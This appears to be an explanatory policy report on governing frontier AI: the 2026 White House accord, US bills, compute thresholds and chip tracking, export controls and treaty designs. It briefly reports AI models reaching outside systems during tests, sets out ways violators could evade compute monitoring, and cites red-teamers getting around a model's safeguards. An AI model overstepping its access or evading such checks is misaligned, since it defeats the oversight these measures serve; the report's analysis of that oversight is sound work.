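The US federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the government's new term for artificial intelligence, and does not mean that the companies had built AI far beyond human ability. Trump ordered the change of term that day, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

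*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of protection that the accord calls for. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the problems get fixed. The clause on hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside systems during tests.

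At first the accord had no dates. In October the government's AI task force began work and told the companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 3 December it agreed a timetable with them, set out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The promise about the board is weaker, as the companies only "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

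The accord is voluntary and, as Mascellino notes, creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company that misses these deadlines breaks no law and cannot be fined. Trump called it "morally binding". When reporters asked him why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

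On paper, the accord goes further than the state laws, since neither California nor New York requires an outside audit. But the companies hire their own auditors and will work out the standards together, and the auditors have no deadline. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed the accord and called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated the matter as largely settled. The accord's text, which mentions that turning the steps into law may make sense over time, is compatible with either view.

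### The bills in Congress

Senator Mark Warner tried to pass a bill on the day of the signing. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes the bill, which would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

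Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill without a vote unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. His objection blocked mandatory reviews that day, and the Senate did not vote on them. Cruz said the bill would give the board and the department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also warned against legislating hastily.

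Cruz had been negotiating his own bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It was stronger than Warner's in some respects. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though the company could then go to court. The negotiators disagreed about who should test the models, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by late September.

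Both Cruz's draft and the White House's plans would also pre-empt, or override, state laws on AI. Congress can do this because federal law prevails over conflicting state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal them by himself. In March 2026 the administration published a four-page framework asking Congress to override them. By then Colorado, California, Utah and Texas all had laws governing private companies' use of AI, according to Campus Technology's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for AI* (2026).

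A federal law that pre-empts state AI laws could raise the minimum legal safety requirements for developers or remove them. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, require audits of frontier developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). For catastrophic risk, this could improve on SB 53 if the auditors were independent and started promptly. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A freeze without the audits would leave American developers with few safety duties other than those imposed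 by other countries.

The Democrats' gains in the November elections may restart the bargaining. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are now possible. Some Republicans want mandatory rules too. Senator Josh Hawley, for example, has called for compulsory testing before release.

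### Who could stop a dangerous model

A misaligned AI can do harm before anybody sells it, so a law meant to end the acute risk period would have to cover training and internal use as well as release.

| Instrument | Furthest step it reaches | Can officials halt training under it? | Can officials halt a release under it? | Does it cover use inside the company? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and Code | Power to stop, for release in the EU | No | Yes, the Commission can demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | Partly: the Act largely exempts purely internal use, but the Code covers risks during development |
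| SB 53 | Duty to follow one's own framework | No | No | Yes, and large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the risks |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Duty to follow one's own framework | No | No | Yes, through the framework |
| China's generative AI rules | Close to licensing, for public services | No | Yes, for services to the public in China | No |
| White House Accord | Outside audit, as a promise | No | No | Partly: it covers monitoring during training |

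None of the five gives an official the power to halt a training run. The Code comes closest, because its signatories agree to continue developing a model only if they find the risk acceptable. Each company makes that judgment itself, although the AI Office can question it.

Knowledge of the risks and the power to act on them also belong to different authorities. California's officials will receive regular summaries of the risks from models that a company uses only internally, but they cannot order the company to stop using them. The Commission can remove a model from the European market, but a company might use the model for its own research for months before offering it in Europe. The Senate draft would not obviously fill this gap either, since the power that Reuters' sources described applied to releases.

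### Whether strict rules spread

If a strict law in one large market changed behaviour everywhere, a process would need far fewer laws. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the global spread of European rules the Brussels effect. A company that sells in Europe has to meet European standards, and will often meet them everywhere if making two versions of a product costs more than making one.

Frontier AI fits this argument in one respect, because training a model is so expensive that a developer is unlikely to train a separate one for Europe. Once the developer has tested the model for biological weapons knowledge and secured the weights against theft, people in other countries benefit too.

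Sales of the model are much easier to divide by region. In 2024 Meta withheld its new image-reading Llama models from Europe, citing the unpredictability of European regulation, and released them elsewhere. A company can also switch on a classifier for European users only. So the effect is probably strong for work done on the model itself and weak for restrictions on who may use it.

Governments also sometimes copy one another's laws. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, sets safety duties for models above a compute threshold, though the government promised at least a year without fines. New York's law came to resemble California's only by becoming weaker, so copying a law can create a common minimum standard that is still low.

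The Brussels effect also depends on a company wanting European customers. A military laboratory does not need them, and neither does a developer that keeps its most capable model for its own research.

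## How control of computing power limits AI development

A military laboratory can do without European customers, but it still needs chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs probably use more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, and developers get perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, one H100 would need about 7,900 years to do 10²⁶ operations, while ten thousand would need nine and a half months and draw about 10 megawatts of electricity.

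Only a few companies can make such chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the specialized memory. Governments that supervised these five companies could track nearly every new frontier chip as it left the factory. They can't control algorithms this way, because anyone can copy them.

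Full control of computing power would have four parts. Officials would track each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre and find the chips that people already own. They would set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, and check in monitored data centres that nobody broke the rule.

### An example with sixteen chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) details such a scheme as part of a treaty proposed by MIRI. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

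A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so at 40% of full speed, 16 chips can do

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year.

They would need about five years for a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP, but under three weeks for a run of 10²² FLOP. The owner of a small cluster could therefore evade monitoring quite easily, but could not break the prohibition quickly. Using less precise arithmetic would cut the five years to two and a half, because H100s run about twice as fast that way.

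The limit of 10²⁴ is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that much computation to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and a limit that is too high could be fatal. Other proposals allow more. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests 10²⁵, and two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would allow licensed runs up to 10²⁷.

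### Finding the chips

Most frontier chips belong to large companies that do not hide them. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Finding the data centres that house the chips is harder. Epoch AI had located them for only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large data centres.

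Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from missing chips depends on how many escape monitoring, not on their share of the total. On this view, missing chips still matter as new ones are added, even though the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The time a hidden cluster would need for a forbidden run supports their argument, because it depends on the cluster's size and not on how many chips exist elsewhere.

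| Hidden H100s | What an outsider might notice | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | Almost nothing, since they fit in a 12-metre container | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant and a constant 10-megawatt load | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | A very large site that is difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 29 days |

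Satellite images work well for finding larger data centres. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Even large sites might escape notice if their owners disguised them, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

A limit of 10²⁶ is far easier to enforce than one of 10²⁴. To break the higher limit within a year, a violator would need a site large enough for satellites to find, whereas a container of chips would be enough to break the lower one in under ten months. Enforcing a low limit therefore depends on knowing where the chips originally went. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise recommend tracking chips over searching for secret data centres.

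### How thresholds age

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If a model needs C₀ FLOP today and efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then after t years it needs

C₀ / gᵗ.

The time until the requirement falls to C₁ is therefore ln(C₀/C₁) / ln g. If efficiency triples each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP now will need 10²⁴ after ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

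| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until a 10²⁶ model needs only 10²⁴ | Years until 16 H100s could train it in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 50-fold | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Scher and colleagues use the threefold figure, which comes from historical data. Anson Ho gave a much higher estimate in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. His best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 50. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy". Companies rarely reveal how much compute they used, and models soon reach the maximum score on any test that might measure progress over many years.

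Other estimates vary just as widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers about threefold from the falling prices of open models, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold, with a range from 1 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how little compute later models need to match a level that others have already reached. Latecomers have advantages, including the chance to train on a stronger model's answers, so 60-fold probably overstates how fast the frontier becomes more efficient. However, the latecomers' rate may be the right one for a threshold meant to stop anybody from building a dangerous model.

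Algorithmic progress might weaken a compute threshold more slowly than data from frontier models suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some innovations help large training runs much more than small ones. In one comparison, the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the pattern holds at larger scales, someone cheating with only small runs would gain less from new algorithms than a frontier developer does. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, one-millionth of Scher and colleagues' limit.

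Limiting chips might also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute for their experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this progress as dependent on compute. In the model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. The model assumes that AI researchers could not set off rapid progress through software alone. That assumption is hard to rely on now that AI does much of the work in AI companies.

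The limits would have to fall every year to keep the same level of protection. If they fell threefold each year, the cap of 16 unmonitored chips would drop to a single chip in two and a half years, or in just over one year if they fell tenfold. Officials would then have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether that is possible, and think it would be wrong even if it were. To avoid this, they would restrict some AI research as well as chips.

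Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel lower the compute threshold whenever a model reaches a given test score with less compute than before. The European Commission can already change the EU's threshold without a full parliamentary vote, but some researchers want it to raise the figure, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations. Compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more of them. A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models therefore has to rise, but one meant to prevent a particular danger has to fall as models need less compute to reach the same capability. Legislators who copy a number from one kind of law into the other will set the wrong threshold.

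### Ways around a threshold

A developer can spread a training run over many sites. Sixty clusters of 16 H100s, each within Scher and colleagues' cap, could together do 10²⁴ FLOP in a month if they lost no efficiency. They would lose some because chips must constantly exchange updates during training, and connections between sites are slow. But startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, as Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, though those models are far smaller than frontier ones.

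Large training runs require chips to exchange data constantly, and Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting such runs by restricting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast connections inside the group and a very slow one to the outside. It could still answer users' questions, which requires sending only text, but it could not usefully join a larger training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment. Ansari considers limits built into chips speculative and notes that training methods increasingly need less communication between chips.

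A model can also gain ability after its main training. Reasoning models work longer on difficult questions, but a training threshold does not count this computation because it happens each time the model is used. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a finding that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks. Developers can also improve a model trained below the threshold by training it further. Scher and colleagues would cap this further training separately, at 10²³ FLOP, but they have no comparable limit on use. They write that if a dangerous model already existed, governments would also have to control its use, which would be more invasive.

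### Checking what the chips are doing

The EU's threshold relies on developers to report their own compute. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-based methods that could support independent checks and rated how close each was to practical use.

| Method | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors count chips and examine the site | Usable now | It takes many people and needs the host's consent |
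| Workload classification | Software recognises training by its use of power, chips and networks | Usable now with cooperative owners | It was 95% accurate in friendly tests, but nobody has tested it systematically against disguise |
| Location check | A server times a chip's replies | Near-term | A cheat who extracts the chip's secret key could fake the location |
| Proof of training | The developer saves snapshots of the model, and inspectors rerun samples | Needs research | Both sides must trust the computer used for the reruns |
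| On-chip meter | The chip counts its own operations | Needs research | Nobody has a working prototype |
| Off-switch | The chip stops unless an authority renews its licence | Needs research | The authority gains power over every user |
| Joint approval | A run starts only when several governments sign | Speculative | Nobody has a working prototype |

The location check relies on the speed of light. A signal covers at most 300 km in a millisecond, so a round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A chip in Singapore could answer much sooner. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

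The methods that would reveal most about training are the least ready. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If the compute needed for a given ability fell tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, it would fall by a factor of about 300,000 in five and a half years. A tamper-resistant processor that supervises an AI chip from outside may be a faster option. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years, then add it to existing chips.

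They also argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could start work immediately if governments let them in, and if they could not tell what a data centre was doing, they could require its owner to switch it off. But inspectors would still need to know which clusters exist. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster, as evidence of how its owner uses the chips, but this method would not find clusters that the owner never declared.

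### The American export controls

The only large-scale attempt to control frontier chips so far is the American effort to keep them from China, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The bureau's rules have changed direction several times, as BIS's *News and Updates* and ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) show.

| Date | Change | Effect |
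| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Exporters need a licence to send certain advanced chips to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | BIS covers more chips and countries | Tighter |
| January 2025 | BIS announces a rule on access to AI chips worldwide | Tighter on paper, but BIS said in May that it would not enforce it |
| January 2026 | BIS considers sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case | Looser |
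| July 2026 | The government and some companies of the United Arab Emirates can buy advanced chips without a licence | Looser |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad | Tighter |

Smugglers have evaded the controls on a large scale. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling was happening, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate that restricted chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China. That is roughly the power demand of 1.5 million H100s, which together could do 10²⁶ operations in about two days. The chips presumably have many owners, but a tiny fraction of the chips would be enough for a frontier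 training run.

Fines may not be enough to stop this. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for illegally exporting $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China. The fine was the legal maximum, twice the value of the sales. By the same calculation that applies to fines on AI developers, a seller with a 50% profit margin would still gain on average if its chance of having to pay such a fine were below 25%.

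Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how firms such as Megaspeed filled data centres in Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and rented out the computing power. Megaspeed has also come under scrutiny over possible smuggling, and says it complies with the law.

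Under the new rule, which took effect on 19 November, foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies must get a licence within 90 days. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that shipments of the restricted chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences too, unless an American company runs the data centre. The rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies, which could become another loophole if officials do not check what those systems do.

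Part of the delay was political. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule after accusing the Commerce Department of moving too slowly. Commerce had neither enforced nor replaced the abandoned worldwide rule for about 18 months, while billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres serving Chinese AI companies. Three days after BIS announced the new rule, Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The summit "produced no new agreement" on advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

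### Slowing China or helping its chipmakers

The controls have probably kept China short of computing power. Epoch AI attributed under 6% of the world's chips to China, though its count could easily miss smuggled ones. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* argues that the controls have widened the American lead in compute. Their effect on Chinese AI is less clear. In 2025, after three years of controls, Scher and colleagues estimated that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if American developers stopped, but nobody knows how small that gap would have been without the controls.

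Huang has argued that American companies hold back their Chinese rivals by competing with them abroad. This argument benefits Nvidia, but it is plausible. A ban on imports gives Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers, much as the Montreal Protocol did for makers of CFC substitutes. How quickly they can supply those customers depends largely on their access to manufacturing equipment, which the United States and its allies also restrict. The controls could therefore slow Chinese AI for several years but leave China with a stronger chip industry afterwards.

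The controls have one clear benefit for a pivotal process, which Scher and Thiergart note: they keep computing power in fewer countries, so inspectors need the cooperation of fewer governments. But the controls don't restrict what American developers build, and they encourage China to leave the shared supply chain that makes chips easy to track. Foreign officials can track chips made by TSMC, but they would need the Chinese government's consent to track chips made entirely in China. The November rule adds to the pressure on China to leave by making it harder for Chinese chip designers to work with TSMC.

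## International agreements to halt or limit frontier AI

The Chinese government has little reason to let foreign officials count its chips unless its own officials can count American ones. The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 proposes such a bargain in detail. It limits chips and training runs, and also covers who makes decisions, which research has to stop, and what happens to countries that refuse to take part.

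### A council of two

The United States and China would join first, because most frontier developers are based there. Scher and colleagues expect that if only these two countries stopped, a developer in another country would catch up within a couple of years. The two would therefore have to bring all other countries into the agreement.

The two powers would govern through an Executive Council and would at first be its only members. The Council would set policy and appoint the head of a technical body, which would run the agreement day to day. The Council could make new decisions only if both powers agreed, and either power could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

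This arrangement gives both powers a reason to join, but it weakens inspections. One vote on the Council would be enough to stop a challenge inspection, whereas the chemical weapons ban requires three quarters. Either power could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres or an ally's. Each would have to rely heavily on its own satellites, spies and informants. The draft makes that easier by forbidding members to hide activities from one another's satellites and by requiring the technical body to share everything it learns with both powers.

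### What nobody could build

The draft prohibits superintelligence, which it defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict whether a training run will produce such an AI, so the draft enforces the ban by limiting training compute. Officials would presume that anyone who broke those limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence.

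A developer who wanted to train a model using between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit its code and data for review. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

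People could go on using existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Scher and colleagues think governments could stop people from training these models much further, but not from using them.

### Why limits on chips are not enough

Chip limits leave researchers free to find better ways of using the chips. Steady progress would give officials some warning that their limits were becoming too loose, but a sudden advance might not. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computation needed to reach a given ability about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A completely different kind of AI might need few specialised chips.

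The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered groups of chips, and more efficient AI chips. Officials would monitor some of this work and prohibit the rest, and countries could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited part. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue if it did not advance general abilities. That boundary would be hard to draw, because a method that helps a model learn from fewer medical scans might also help it learn other things.

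American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where former frontier researchers work, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as they did with Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

### How to check research

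Small experiments are very hard to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would probably need more chips before it could rely on its discoveries.

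Scher lists 28 measures that could help to enforce research limits.

| Target | Number of measures | Examples | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, sting operations | Research leaves few physical traces apart from the chips |
| Organisations known to have the necessary skills | 12 | AI review of their code, resident auditors, advance registration of research | A secret project would not register |
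| Monitored chips | 5 | Checks for new training methods, screening of what people ask AI models to do | Officials would have to find nearly all the chips |
| Spread of knowledge and models | 3 | Better security for models that can do AI research | Skilled state hackers could probably still steal them |

He considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the best ways to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, offers whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. For known organisations, he prefers automated checks, which could protect trade secrets by alerting a human inspector only when something looked wrong.

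Checking the code run on large monitored clusters would also make secret discoveries less useful. A hidden laboratory might invent a better training method, but it could not use the method on one of those clusters without revealing it to inspectors.

A ban would also discourage many people from doing frontier research. Scher guesses that effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If it fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, efficiency that would have tripled each year would instead grow by about 12% a year, since 3^0.1 ≈ 1.12. A limit that would otherwise become obsolete in four years would then last about forty. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows how closely progress follows effort or how much effort would stop.

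Scher expects that by the time an agreement takes effect, AI will be doing much of AI research, and perhaps all of it. A secret project would then need chips and a capable model, but hardly any human experts who might inform on it, and the threat of prison does not deter AI systems. He thinks hidden data centres are the hardest problem, and he is unsure how easily countries could verify limits on research.

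This also makes the 2025 draft somewhat out of date. Scher and colleagues focused on preventing new training because they judged that the models of the time could not contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption is no longer safe, so an agreement would now also need controls on how models are used.

### Outsiders, cheats and countries that leave

Countries outside the agreement would by default be refused AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Like the trade limits in the Montreal Protocol, this rewards countries for joining. Non-members could still rent computing power from monitored data centres, although members could withdraw that access too. Taiwan's disputed status complicates signing treaties, so Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

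A member accused of breaking the rules would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions" against a country or group trying to build superintelligence. These could include sabotaging computers, seizing chips or bombing a data centre. The attacker would have to state publicly what would make it stop, and other members would agree not to retaliate.

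The attacker would not need the Council's permission, though the Council would review the attack afterwards. Because the Council needs consensus, the United States and China could each presumably veto a finding against itself. To a small country, the agreement might therefore feel much like a pivotal act by two great powers. Enforcement between the two powers, both nuclear-armed, would depend on each fearing what the other might do.

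Scher and colleagues prefer to spell out the threat of force because they think a clear threat deters cheating better and written conditions make abuse less likely. But a government that wants to attack a rival could also use these conditions as an excuse.

A country could leave the agreement after giving 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. It would still face attack if it then tried to build superintelligence. A determined government might defy these terms and threats. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. A stronger option would be to install switches that let each power permanently disable the other's AI chips.

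### Three objections

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, exposing some secrets to inspectors, and hurting industry and financial markets. They also name two likely causes of failure, which are countries refusing to join and member governments running secret projects. A government that suspected a rival of cheating might abandon the agreement and race to build superintelligence first.

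Critics could reasonably conclude that the treaty is unenforceable. Supporters can reply that a large secret project needs many chips and many people, any of whom might inform on it, and that a government gains nothing by building superintelligence if it expects the result to kill everyone. This last point does not apply to a leader who expects to keep control of a superintelligence.

Keeping existing chips also lets a country break the agreement quickly. If countries destroyed their AI chips and the factories that make them, one that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this because they trust inspectors to notice a violation in time, and because people would no longer be able to use AI that is already safe.

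A second objection is that a long halt would give up the benefits of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues answer that people would keep existing models and could develop new ones for particular purposes, and that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify giving up the remaining benefits. The more capable models are when a halt begins, the more benefits people would keep. But if those models can also help build superintelligence, governments will have to restrict their use, and people will lose some of those benefits.

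A third objection is that the agreement would help authoritarian governments by giving them lists of chips, control over research and a reason to watch scientists. The reply is that the current course could be worse, because whoever controls an aligned superintelligence might gain unrivalled power. Scher and colleagues think as few as one to ten people could have that control. They propose joint control, narrow legal powers and openness as safeguards, and the draft would offer whistleblowers asylum abroad.

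This reply shows that racing is dangerous, but not that the safeguards would work. Scher himself warns that governments could misuse the measures on his list for political repression. A reporting line for whistleblowers carries less of this risk than software that monitors researchers' computers, because it gives a government much less power.

### Who may build

Other designs would give up less. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes giving one international project a monopoly on advanced AI. Everyone else would have to stay below a compute threshold, which the paper suggests setting at 10²⁴ FLOP. The project would work in a highly secure facility cut off from the internet, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. It would first try to build models as capable as existing ones but provably safe, and would move on to more powerful models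 only if it succeeded. Member countries would share the benefits.

A monopoly removes competitive pressure, but not the danger that the project itself will make a mistake. It also has to balance security against openness, because each country with access to the research is another possible source of leaks. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a single centre might make slower progress on safety than many independent groups. They do not discuss whether governments would agree to such a project.

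Governments could also limit AI without halting it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a cap on training compute that members would raise in steps as they met agreed conditions. This would preserve more of AI's benefits than a halt. But models would keep improving below the cap, because developers could still find better data and algorithms, and this is the weakness that the research restrictions are meant to fix.

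| Design | Who may train above the limit | What everyone else may do | Research into better methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Nobody, apart from approved exceptions | Use existing models and train smaller ones | Mostly prohibited |
| MAGIC | One international project | Build less advanced models | The project alone does the most advanced work |
| Cap considered by Finke | Nobody, until members raise the cap | Build anything below the cap | Open to everyone |

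*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) combines parts of these designs. The treaty would prohibit models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and human-level AI of any size, without separately banning research. A new international agency would study how to control powerful AI and could lift the cap once it had compelling evidence of success. The treaty would also prohibit possessing or using models above the cap, which is hardly practical now that so many people have downloaded them.

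One design could also follow another. Scher and colleagues suggest that a carefully monitored global project might be one of the conditions for ending the halt they propose.

### When the restrictions should end

Most people who want a halt want it to end eventually, so an agreement needs an exit condition. Earlier treaties offer little help in writing one. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none states criteria for ending because it has achieved its purpose. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied country can leave. A ban on biological weapons can be permanent because nobody is waiting for benefits from the weapons, but a permanent halt to AI would withhold benefits that many people are waiting for.

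A good exit condition would be accurate, meaning that countries could meet it only once the danger was under control, and verifiable, so that members could agree on whether they had met it. Finke finds that these two aims usually conflict.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy, in Finke's judgment | Verifiability, in Finke's judgment | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Developers can prepare to race as soon as the limits end |
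| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Weaker models may be safe when stronger ones are not |
| Countries create a global AI project | Medium | High | A country whose participation is essential can block it |
| Safety research and other preparations succeed | High | Medium | Experts disagree about how much progress is enough |

A safety test can also be easy to verify and still give the wrong answer. Finke describes a company that paid people to look for ways around a model's safeguards. In about 3,000 hours, none of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the company opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If an agreement had used the first test as its exit condition, members would have relaxed the limits too early.

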